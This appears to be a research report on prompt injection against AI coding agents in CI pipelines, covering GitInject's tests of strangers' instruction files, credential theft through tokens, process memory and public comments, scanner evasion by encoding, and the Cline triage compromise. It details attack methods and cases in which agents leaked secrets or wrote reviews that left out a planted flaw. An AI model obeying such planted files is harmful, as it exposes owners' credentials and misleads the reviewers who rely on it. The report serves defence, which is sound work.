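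Aikido's claim to be first is doubtful. Daelman calls the work the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" in one place and "one of the first verified instances" in another. The second description is safer because GitHub had already received a report of adnanthekhan's attack on Copilot, which also used prompt injection to reach pipeline secrets, and had fixed the flaw. But the general pattern, in which untrusted event text reaches a model and a workflow acts on the model's output, is well supported. Wang and colleagues found it in public workflows, Guan's team exploited it in several products, and Microsoft (2026) describes the same sequence.

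An agent that fetches an issue's text itself reads the same words as one given the text in its prompt, so fetching the text separately cannot replace a limit on who may start the agent or what it may do. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command, which keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions. Their five rules would not flag the prompt in such a workflow as tainted, because the stranger doesn't control the number. However, Aikido's Daelman reports that once maintainers open Claude Code to everyone, an attacker who can start it can almost always get it to leak a privileged token, even if Claude fetches the text itself. Aikido hasn't published the tests behind this claim.

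## What happens when a pull request brings its own instruction files?

If a pull request contains an instruction file, an AI reviewer may load it as guidance from the project's owners and follow it while reviewing that pull request. Most of the evidence comes from Isbarov and colleagues, who tested this on live workflows. Seven of the nine models they tried followed instructions in a stranger's file, and four of those seven had refused the same instructions when they appeared in the pull request's description.

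### How a stranger's file becomes the owner's guidance

Human contributors learn through review which commands to run, what a pull request must contain, and when a change counts as finished. Coding agents often start a task without that history, so projects write this guidance down for them. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories, most of it is in AGENTS.md, an open format, and CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. Estimates of how many projects have such files depend heavily on the sample. The census cites figures from 5% of mature repositories to 21.7% of those that use agents, while *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a study that found them in 90.6% of repositories configured for agentic tools.

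An agent looks for instruction files when a session starts. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the agent adds their contents to its prompt and keeps them there for the whole session. In a pipeline, the agent looks in the copy of the repository that the checkout step placed on the runner. If that copy includes a stranger's changes, it also includes any instruction file the stranger added or rewrote, so the stranger's instructions are in the agent's prompt before it reads the pull request.

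The three big vendors' tools all trust project instruction files, as Isbarov and colleagues describe. Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, the Codex command-line tool searches the directory tree for AGENTS.md, and Claude Code Action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. The agent needs to learn a project's conventions, and it would be much less useful if it could ignore them. But the tools trust a file based on its name and location, and anyone who can open a pull request can choose both.

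Attackers could already attack code editors in a similar way. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, a test framework that used planted rule files to make GitHub Copilot and Cursor run malicious commands, with success rates as high as 84%. In an editor, a developer is at the keyboard and has adopted the file from a public collection, whereas in a pipeline nobody is watching and the file arrives with the change under review.

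### Why the ordinary trigger lets the file in

A `pull_request` run checks out the proposed change, which gives the agent the contributor's version of the instruction file. A `pull_request_target` run gives it the owner's version unless the maintainers have made the job fetch the fork's, as they had at Ambient Code. The usual advice to use `pull_request` for outside contributions and avoid `pull_request_target` therefore has the side effect of giving the agent instruction files written by strangers.

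GitHub's limits on runs from forks still apply, so Isbarov and colleagues needed `pull_request_target` to steal a Gemini API key. They argue that even the ordinary `pull_request` trigger gives weaker protection than maintainers expect against theft of the workflow token and manipulation of the review. GitHub designed that trigger to contain untrusted code, but here the agent already runs with the job's authority, and an outsider can direct it with plain English instructions.

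That argument is more convincing for reviews than for tokens, since a thief gains little from a read-only token on a public repository. Both attacks also need a working agent, and on this trigger a commercial agent can't call its model unless the project has supplied the API key without using a stored secret. If a project switches to `pull_request_target` to get the key and then fetches the fork's files, the stranger can use an instruction file to steer an agent that has access to secrets.

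### How GitInject works

Isbarov and colleagues' framework, GitInject, runs real workflows on GitHub's own machines. For each test, it creates a public repository with a workflow, source files and any secrets the workflow needs, then opens a malicious pull request or issue. GitHub starts the job as it would for any project. When the job ends, GitInject checks the result through GitHub's API, for example by looking for a token in a public comment, and then deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every run.

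Some attacks succeed when a review omits something, which no simple check of the repository can detect. For these attacks, the researchers used a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to grade the review against a written rubric, and they read every verdict they reported.

They tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows built around four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. They ran each attack five times on each model selected for it, and on GitHub the five runs always gave the same result. The table counts pairs of an attack and a workflow, and a pair is a success if the attack worked on at least one of the models tested. The category names come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics.

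| Category | What the attacker wanted | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | A workflow token or API key | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Defense evasion | A review that misses a malicious change | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 5 of 6 |
| Discovery | A list of the owner's private repositories | 0 of 1 | Not tested | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
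| Impact | A large bill for model use | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |

The attacks succeeded in 15 of 23 pairings, and every vendor's agent failed against at least one that the researchers rated as high severity. The columns don't reliably show which agent is safest, because two of Codex's five failures happened only with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and Cline was also using that model when it failed in the discovery category. In Cline's case, the workflow let anyone who could comment start the agent, and text in an issue led it to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. Allowing only project members to start Cline would have blocked the attack.

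The billing attack worked everywhere because it doesn't require the model to disobey anyone. The attacker submits an extremely long description, and the agent does a lot of expensive work on it. Claude Code Action resends the whole conversation at each step, so the owner pays for the long text several times. The sums are small. One such pull request cost the researchers $1.11 when Claude Opus 4.7 complied and $0.32 when it refused, and they project that a hundred would cost $32 to $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time.

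### A review that misses a planted flaw

The approval test is the most troubling of the eleven because the attacker needs neither a credential nor a command. The researchers opened a pull request that added a module to protect a web application against forged requests. The module had a deliberate flaw that made its comparison of secret tokens take slightly longer the more of a guess was right, which can let an attacker work out a token by timing the replies.

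Claude noticed the flaw when it reviewed the pull request without an instruction file. The researchers then added a CLAUDE.md that put this kind of problem out of scope for the review. Claude followed the file, describing the comparison as properly handled and raising only points unrelated to security. Equivalent files worked on Codex and Gemini CLI. Overall, seven of the nine models missed the flaw in all five runs.

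Many security controls detect agent actions such as running a command or contacting an outside server, so they can miss an attack that makes the agent leave a sentence out of a review. Taking away the agent's shell doesn't help. In GitInject's trials of defenses, attacks still manipulated reviews after that step. Stopping the agent from merging code doesn't help much either, because a maintainer may merge the change based on the review.

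The test used a subtle flaw of a kind that human reviewers also overlook, so it doesn't show that an instruction file could hide a blatant backdoor. The instruction file is also part of the pull request, so a maintainer can see it in the list of changed files. The attack is most dangerous to projects that use AI review instead of having a maintainer read that list.

### The same instructions in the description and in the file

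Isbarov and colleagues also tested whether the models would obey the same words outside an instruction file. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model by each route, excluding the billing attack and the tests on Cline. The GPT models faced only two text attacks because the Codex workflow doesn't handle issues.

| Model | Attacks in pull request or issue text | Attacks in an instruction file |
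|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in the pull request's text, and seven followed every instruction in the file. To compare the two routes more closely, the researchers kept the model and workflow fixed and delivered the same instructions through the file and through the description. They tested two attacks on each of the seven models that had followed a file, for a total of 14 comparisons. In 10 of them, the attack succeeded only through the file. The other four, where it succeeded by both routes, were both attacks on GPT-4o mini and the approval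 attack on each of the two Gemini Flash models. The 14 comparisons exclude Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which resisted both attacks by both routes. With those two models included, the attack succeeded only through the file in 10 of 18 comparisons.

The clearest case is an instruction to reveal the Gemini API key. It failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when it came in the pull request's description, but succeeded in all five on each model when it came in GEMINI.md.

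Results this uniform are unusual for language models, and could have come from wordings that only just worked. To check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of two attacks ten ways for each route, then ran every version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacks succeeded in every rewritten file and failed in every rewritten description, so the results are unlikely to be a fluke of wording, at least for the one model and workflow tested.

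Isbarov and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the software around the model. They write that once this software has loaded a stranger's file as guidance, the model can't distinguish it from one the owner wrote. This slightly overstates the case, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the files, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at Ambient Code. Apparently, a model can sometimes tell from the contents that something is wrong. But owners do legitimately tell reviewers to skip certain things, and a model with only the file as evidence has little reason to doubt such an instruction.

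### GitLab and Hugging Face

The attack needs only a checkout step that puts a stranger's file where the agent will load it, and platforms other than GitHub have such a step too. The researchers tried two of the Claude Code attacks, token theft and the manipulated review, on GitLab and on Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing site that also accepts pull requests. They ran each attack five times by each route. With the instruction file, both attacks worked every time on both platforms, as they had on GitHub.

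Instructions in the description failed every time on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the same instructions led to token theft in all five runs and a manipulated review in one of five. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the owner's configuration, but they didn't examine its internals.

The researchers also wrote both of these pipelines themselves, so the results aren't direct evidence about GitLab's own AI product, Duo. They didn't test Jenkins, Bitbucket or self-hosted machines. The same precondition applies on other platforms, and a maintainer can check whether it is met by finding out which version of the instruction file the agent reads.

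### Why simulated benchmarks missed these attacks

Most research on prompt injection uses simulations, in which the model asks for a tool and a test program returns a made-up reply. Simulations are cheap and safe, but Isbarov and colleagues found that they wrongly predicted the outcome of most attacks that work in real pipelines. They ported a set of pipeline attacks to three well-known benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the predictions with live runs. The comparison covered 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 succeeded in live runs and 55 failed.

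| Benchmark | Successful live attacks it missed | Failed live attacks it counted as successes | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 55 (15%) | 74% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 80% |

The last column is misleading. InjecAgent and ToolEmu match the actual results more often than AgentDojo does only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most attacks do.

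The benchmarks missed attacks because there was no runner behind the simulated tools. On a real runner, the checkout step may leave the workflow token on disk, where an agent can find and use it. In a simulation, the model can follow the attacker's instruction and get an empty reply, which the benchmark records as a failed attack. The simulations also lacked an instruction file loaded with the owner's authority. AgentDojo produced false alarms because it lacked protections that the real runners had. Their sandbox removed credentials from the environment that commands could see, and their network rules blocked some outside connections.

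The percentages depend on which attacks the researchers chose. Six of the ten tasks relied on features that exist only on a live runner, so the high miss rates are unsurprising. Isbarov and colleagues don't blame the benchmarks, which weren't designed for pipelines, and they think a simulator that modeled the runner would do better. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust a vendor who cites a general benchmark score as evidence that a pipeline agent is safe.

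Live testing also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest ideas, and one was that text in a failed test's log could lead a repair agent to move a release label onto unreviewed code. Everyone who downloaded that release would then get the unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started when the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork. For events from forks, GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for. A simulation of the model and its tools would not have included that rule. The researchers dropped the attack from their results.

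### How far the results reach

Five runs per attack are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The researchers calculate that, at 95% confidence, an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that succeeded all five times could have a rate as low as 56.6%. The small samples don't undermine the gap between the two routes, which appears across several models and in the rewording test, but they do make the individual zeros uncertain. For example, no instruction-file attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but that result comes from two attacks and ten runs, and an attacker can try many more times.

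The researchers used the vendors' published example workflows for GitHub, but switched Google's to `pull_request_target`, an option that Google documents with a security warning. The Gemini results therefore apply to projects that have made the same change. A project that runs Google's example as published is less exposed, at least to theft of the API key.

The study covers only fully automatic review. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each run from an outside contributor. Refusing approval prevents all of these attacks, but if the maintainer approves, the agent runs exactly as it did in the tests.

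These results may also be out of date, because Isbarov and colleagues reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing, and any of those companies may have changed its product since. Microsoft reports that Anthropic fixed a related flaw in Claude Code 2.1.128, which stops the agent's file-reading tool from reaching credentials held in the runner's memory. That fix doesn't affect whether the agent follows instructions in a stranger's CLAUDE.md.

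### Do better models solve the problem?

GitInject found mixed results on whether newer models better resist malicious instruction files. The newest Claude and GPT models it tested resisted files that older models in the same families followed. But the newest Gemini model, also the most capable of the three Gemini models tested, followed both instruction files. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend, and Isbarov and colleagues don't claim one.

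Much more evidence comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Participants placed text in something the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a file in a repository. To win, they had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep its final message free of any sign that something had gone wrong. The 41 scenarios included 15 for coding agents, some of them modeled on pull request review.

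No model resisted every attack. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding scenarios had the lowest average success rate, 2.51%, compared with 4.82% for agents that used other kinds of tools. The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

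A model's general ability did not predict its resistance to attacks well. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attackers succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. They found a weak correlation (r = −0.31) that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, so a project can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

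These rates don't translate easily into the risk for a real pipeline. Attackers in the competition could see the agent's conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which outsiders usually don't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound on what a single attempt can achieve. But the concealment rule lowered the rates by excluding attacks that did the harm but left a trace in the final message. In a pipeline, such an attack would still succeed, because the attacker already has the stolen token by the time anyone reads the agent's comment.

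Repetition matters more than either. An attacker can open many pull requests, and in the competition successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace as people went on trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, a hundred attempts would give

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Real attempts aren't independent, and some targets are much harder to attack than others. In the main rounds, participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

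Attacks also carried over between models. When the researchers reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker who finds a way past a well-defended model can therefore use the same attack on many others.

Models have improved a good deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from this year's competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates aren't comparable with the competition's, which are for single attempts. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to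 99.79%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against an automated attacker, which its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as a model built to find such weaknesses on a scale that human testers can't match.

Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

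*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, however, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and tests office workflows rather than pipelines, but its results fit a pattern that Dziemian and colleagues also describe, in which new attacks defeat defenses that had scored perfectly against old ones. The attacks in OpenAI's external test date from April or earlier, months before Astra's release, so nobody had tailored them to Astra.

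A more basic reason for caution about applying these scores to instruction files is that the attacker's text in the competition always arrived as data the agent came across during its task. Most models in GitInject already resisted attacks by that route. A high score shows that a model is good at refusing orders from a web page or a code comment, but not how it treats a file that its own software presents as the owner's rules, which it should normally follow. GitInject is the relevant test for that, and its newest models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It didn't cover GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so it is still unknown how current models handle a stranger's instruction file.

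### Loading only the owner's version

Isbarov and colleagues recommend that a pipeline exclude every file that configures an agent when the code comes from an untrusted branch, so the agent never reads a stranger's instruction file. Doing so may have little downside. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites a study in which repository instruction files did not significantly improve performance on coding tasks and raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%. However, that study measured how well agents fix code, and an agent reviewing code may need a project's conventions more.

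It is hard to know which files to exclude because the vendor decides what an agent loads, and the list changes with new versions. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that since version 2.1.277 Claude Code also reads AGENTS.md by default if a project has no CLAUDE.md, so a maintainer's rule that covers only CLAUDE.md may no longer be enough. The handbook also describes a setting that makes Claude Code ignore all project instruction files at launch and use only those an administrator has installed. This setting is more reliable than a list of file names because the maintainer doesn't have to track the vendor's changes. It also ignores the owner's project file, so any guidance the reviewer needs has to come from the administrator's file or the workflow's prompt.

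## How do tokens and secrets leave a pipeline through an agent?

An outsider can steal a credential through an agent only if the agent can reach the credential, the model follows an instruction to fetch it, and the result appears somewhere the outsider can read. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same conditions to decide whether someone can hijack a workflow.

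A maintainer can check in advance what the agent can reach and where its output goes. In most of the published cases, a vendor had already blocked one way of reaching the credential but left another open.

### Where credentials sit during a run

The checkout step uses the workflow token to download the code and, by default, saves a copy in the downloaded repository's settings file so that later steps can push changes without logging in again. The copy is encoded but not encrypted, so any program that can read the file can recover the token.

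Isbarov and colleagues exploited this copy of the token in a workflow that used Codex to review pull requests. Three simpler attempts had failed because the sandbox hid the token from the agent's commands and network rules blocked outside hosts. But the sandbox let the agent read the repository's settings, which contained the token, and it then posted the live token in a public comment.

Checkout has an option that stops it from storing the workflow token. Google's example workflow already used this option, so the same attack would have found nothing there. Without any defense, all nine of the researchers' pull request attacks succeeded on at least one workflow. With the option on, six still succeeded, and the three that failed had all targeted the workflow token. The option doesn't protect the agent's API key, which is stored elsewhere. The agents still completed all five ordinary review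 tasks with the option on.

That key usually sits in an environment variable, a named value that a running program holds and normally copies to every program it starts. The agent needs the key to call its model, but the commands it runs don't, so Gemini CLI, Claude Code Action and Copilot can all remove sensitive variables from the copy that commands receive. But the original stays in the agent's process, and on a Linux runner one program can often inspect another that runs under the same account. In GitInject, a stranger's instruction file got Gemini CLI to recover its API key this way.

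An ordinary GitHub Actions job does little to isolate the programs it runs from one another. ByteByteGo's *The Security Architecture of GitHub Agentic Workflow* explains that everything on the runner, including the agent and the servers that supply its extra tools, shares one trust domain.

The permission to request identity tokens applies to the whole job, so an agent that shares a job with the publishing step can request one too. Maintainers can prevent this by publishing from a separate job and withholding the permission from the agent's job. None of the attacks described in this section used an identity token.

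An attacker normally cannot reach a secret that the agent's job never receives. However, the attacker who stole Cline's publishing token reached it through a cache that two workflows shared.

### How the attacker reads the result

A public comment is the simplest channel. Many workflows automatically post the agent's final answer, so in those workflows the agent can leak secrets this way even without a posting tool.

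Secrets can also leak through run logs, which are less conspicuous because maintainers rarely look at them. Outsiders can read these logs if the repository is public. Whether a log contains the agent's output depends on the configuration. According to Microsoft, Claude Code Action can leak secrets this way if the maintainers have turned on full output.

An agent that writes code can also put a credential in a file and commit it to a pull request. If it has a web tool or an unrestricted shell, it can send the credential straight to the attacker's server.

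A firewall can stop that last kind of transfer, but not a leak through a public comment. The agent has to reach GitHub to do its job, so the firewall must allow that connection. The runner sends the comment to GitHub, which publishes it, and the attacker reads it in a browser. The runner never contacts the attacker directly, so the firewall has no forbidden connection to block.

Data can also leak through other approved destinations. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* describes a flaw in Claude Code that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Claude Code's web tool was pre-approved to contact Hugging Face, and the researchers used the site as a covert channel to send out data from the agent's environment.

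GitHub also scans comments, logs and commits for text that looks like a credential. Scanning works well against accidental leaks, because a key pasted by mistake keeps its usual format. But an attacker can get an agent to change the format before leaking the key, and both Microsoft and the security researcher Aonan Guan got credentials past GitHub's scanner that way.

Restricting what the agent can publish prevents leaks more reliably than inspecting its output. A free-text comment can hold an entire key, but if a script accepts only labels from a short fixed list, the agent's answer can carry hardly any information.

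A stolen API key still works after the job ends, so Microsoft recommends using a separate key for each workflow and setting alerts for calls from new addresses or sudden spikes in use. These measures help the owner notice a theft and limit what has to be replaced, but they don't prevent it.

### Comment and Control

On April 15, 2026, Guan published "Comment and Control", a set of attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The name is a pun on "command and control", the system through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. In these attacks, GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen data. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) reproduces Guan's post.

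Anthropic's tool was Claude Code Security Review, a separate action from Claude Code Action that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, placed no limits on Claude's tools, and passed along all the job's environment variables. A malicious title led Claude to collect the Anthropic API key and the workflow token and report them as a security finding, which the action posted as a comment. An outsider can do this only if the project gives secrets to pull requests from forks, which Guan notes some projects do.

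Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid a $100 bounty. It blocked the one program Guan had used to find the credentials and added security advice to the documentation. It also said it had not designed the action to withstand prompt injection. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle because the reviewer kept many tools it didn't need, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

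In Google's Gemini CLI Action, text in an issue's title and comments led the agent to post its API key publicly. Google paid a $1,337 bounty, according to Guan and SecurityWeek. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* calls the amount undisclosed. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding warnings to the system prompt without changing the agent's tools.

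Adding more warnings to the prompt may not help much. Fendley and colleagues, a team that includes Guan, also stole credentials through a version of the Gemini CLI Action whose prompt already labeled the outsider's text as untrusted and whose agent could run only a short list of commands. They write that Google has since fixed the flaw.

GitHub's Copilot agent had the most protection of the three. It filtered credentials out of the environment that commands received, scanned changes for secrets before pushing them, and restricted network connections with a firewall. Guan got past all of these. The filter didn't cover the agent's own process or its tool server, which held four credentials. The scanner missed the credentials because the agent had encoded them. The firewall allowed connections to GitHub, so the agent could commit the encoded credentials to a pull request.

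GitHub first closed Guan's report, but reopened it after he used Copilot's own code to show that the filter was meant to prevent this exposure. It paid $500, called the problem a known architectural limitation, and said it was exploring further restrictions.

Restrictions can still prevent some thefts. Fendley and colleagues tested three actions with three models each, in private repositories with fake secrets, and compared their own attack tool with two general methods for getting models to break their rules. Two of the actions, Google's and one for Alibaba's Qwen models, restricted what the agent could do. On those two, the general methods sometimes persuaded the models but never stole the secrets. On the third action, which lacked strong restrictions, the general methods succeeded in five of six pairings of method and model.

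The researchers' own tool first worked out what each runner allowed, and it succeeded in all nine combinations after an average of 2.3 to 6 rounds. Partial restrictions can therefore stop an attacker who only knows how to persuade a model, but not one who studies the pipeline, and anyone can read a public project's workflow file. The experiment used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models might resist more attempts.

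### Microsoft's finding about the file-reading tool

Microsoft reported a similar gap in Claude Code Action on June 5, 2026. When a project lets people without write access start the agent, the action automatically removes secrets from the environment of its shell commands. It also supports running those commands in a sandbox. The file-reading tool ran inside the agent's process, so neither protection applied. The tool could read the Anthropic API key and potentially any other credential in that process.

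An attacker needed a workflow that strangers could start, which requires a setting that Anthropic warns against. The attacker also had to overcome the model's tendency to withhold credentials and find a way to read the credential once it was revealed. Microsoft met these conditions in its own test workflow, with the protection for shell commands switched on. Microsoft doesn't report that anyone stole a key from a real project this way.

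The researchers first had an AI model probe the running action for an hour, but this turned up nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the action's code and directing its analysis. They reported it to Anthropic on April 29, and on May 5 Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, which stops the tool from opening a number of sensitive system files.

Attackers could still steal credentials after that fix. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that the researchers who presented in August used an issue to make Claude Code run their code, read arbitrary files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches while the researchers were reporting their findings.

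Microsoft started its research after seeing prompt injection attempts against several vendors' agents in public repositories. In one case, an issue disguised as a feature request led an agent to add hidden code to a documentation page and propose the change in a pull request. If a maintainer had merged it, the code would have stolen login tokens from the site's visitors. The repository was a fork of a major project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice. Keeping secrets off the runner would not have protected those visitors, because the theft would have happened in their browsers.

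The table compares the cases. Each one also required the model to follow the attacker's instructions.

| Case | Credential | Assumed protection | What failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex review workflow, tested by Isbarov and colleagues | Workflow token | Sandbox and network rules | Checkout had left a readable copy on disk | Tell checkout not to store the token |
| Gemini CLI with a stranger's instruction file, tested by Isbarov and colleagues | Gemini API key | Filtered environment for commands | The agent's own process still held the key | Remove shell access, which stopped the tested attack |
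| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic API key and workflow token | Mainly the model's own refusals | The agent had unrestricted tools and every variable | Anthropic blocked one program and updated its advice |
| Gemini CLI Action, in Comment and Control | Gemini API key | Prompt warnings and a short list of commands | The permitted tools could still reach and post the key | Google added warnings to the prompt |
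| GitHub Copilot agent | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | Environment filter, secret scanner and firewall | The filter missed other processes, the scanner missed encoded text, and the firewall allowed GitHub | GitHub said it was exploring further restrictions |
| Claude Code Action, tested by Microsoft | Anthropic API key | Protected environment for shell commands | The file-reading tool ran outside it | Claude Code 2.1.128 blocks sensitive system files |

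### The missing advisories

The Next Web reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, published no advisories for the Comment and Control flaws and assigned no CVEs. A CVE is a numbered entry in a public catalog of vulnerabilities. Security teams use the number to track a flaw, and scanners use it to flag software that needs an update. Without a CVE, a team running an old version may never learn that it is exposed.

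Projects that follow the standard advice to pin an action to an exact commit are the most affected, because they stay on the vulnerable version until someone tells them to upgrade.

The vendors' replies to Guan may partly explain the silence. A CVE usually describes a defect in particular versions of a product, but GitHub regarded the exposure as a limitation of its design, and Anthropic said its action was never meant to resist such attacks. This reasoning is more convincing for GitHub, because it hosts the Copilot agent itself and users have no old copy to replace. But Anthropic had rated its flaw critical and changed the code, so it could have told users which versions were affected.

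A CVE for an action wouldn't lead to a fix in every exposed project, because many of the weaknesses are in workflow files that maintainers wrote themselves or copied from an example. Updating the action doesn't change those files.

Vendors have since begun to assign CVE numbers to flaws of this kind. An expert at the European Union's cybersecurity agency said he would welcome AI companies as CVE Numbering Authorities, which can assign these numbers themselves (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*). Callahan reports in Forkast that Anthropic became one for its own software on July 28, 2026.

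The Claude Code flaw presented at Black Hat is CVE-2026-54316, which PointGuard AI reports affects versions before 2.1.163. A Gemini CLI flaw from the same research, CVE-2026-12537, let a file in the repository run commands before the sandbox started. It affects Gemini CLI versions before 0.39.1 and Gemini CLI Action versions before 0.1.22.

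## How did an issue title lead to an unauthorised release of Cline?

Cline is an open-source AI coding agent with about five million installs, and its maintainers used another agent, Claude, to answer new issues. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that installed a third agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. The job that ran Claude never held that token, but it shared a cache with a release workflow, and the attacker most likely used that cache to get the token. The token still worked in February because Cline had revoked the wrong one.

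### What the triage agent could do

Cline's maintainers added the triage workflow on December 21, 2025, the same month that Aikido's PromptPwnd disclosure described this kind of weakness. The workflow ran Claude Code Action on every new issue so that users would get a first response without waiting for a maintainer.

Adnan Khan, who had earlier found the timing flaw in GitHub's Copilot agent, describes the workflow in *Clinejection* (2026). The maintainers had changed the default setting so that any GitHub user could start the agent, Claude. They had also given it a shell, file editing and web access, far more than it needed to sort issues. The workflow pasted each issue's title straight into the prompt.

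The maintainers had otherwise been careful. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job's workflow token could only read the code and write to issues. The only other credential in the job was the Anthropic API key that Claude needed. Someone reviewing only this job would have expected, at worst, a stolen API key and some vandalized issues.

Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the repository, using his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in the title in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The same model had been the most resistant to attacks in Gray Swan's competition. One likely reason is that the instructions in Khan's title looked like routine work, and the harmful code ran where the model couldn't inspect it first.

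### From the triage job to the release tokens

GitHub gives each repository a cache where workflows can store downloaded dependencies instead of fetching them on every run. At the time, any workflow running on the default branch could read and write that branch's cache, even if its file contained no caching steps. Cline's triage workflow and the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night both ran on the default branch. The nightly workflow took its dependencies from the cache and used them in a job that held publishing tokens.

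The release job therefore used files that a job anyone could trigger might have written. Khan had already shown in other projects that code running in an ordinary job could plant altered files in the cache, even though GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry and the triage job's token couldn't delete one. The next nightly run would pick up those files and execute the attacker's code with access to that run's secrets. The limits on the workflow token couldn't stop the attack because it didn't use that token.

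The nightly job held tokens for npm and for two stores that distribute editor extensions, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and the independent OpenVSX. All three tokens could also publish production releases. The extension stores tie a token to a publisher rather than a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. An npm token can be limited to a single package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

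| Where the attacker was | What they could use there | What let them go further |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the project | A GitHub account | The agent accepted issues from anyone and had a shell |
| Triage job | The runner, the Anthropic API key and write access to issues | The job shared a cache with the nightly release |
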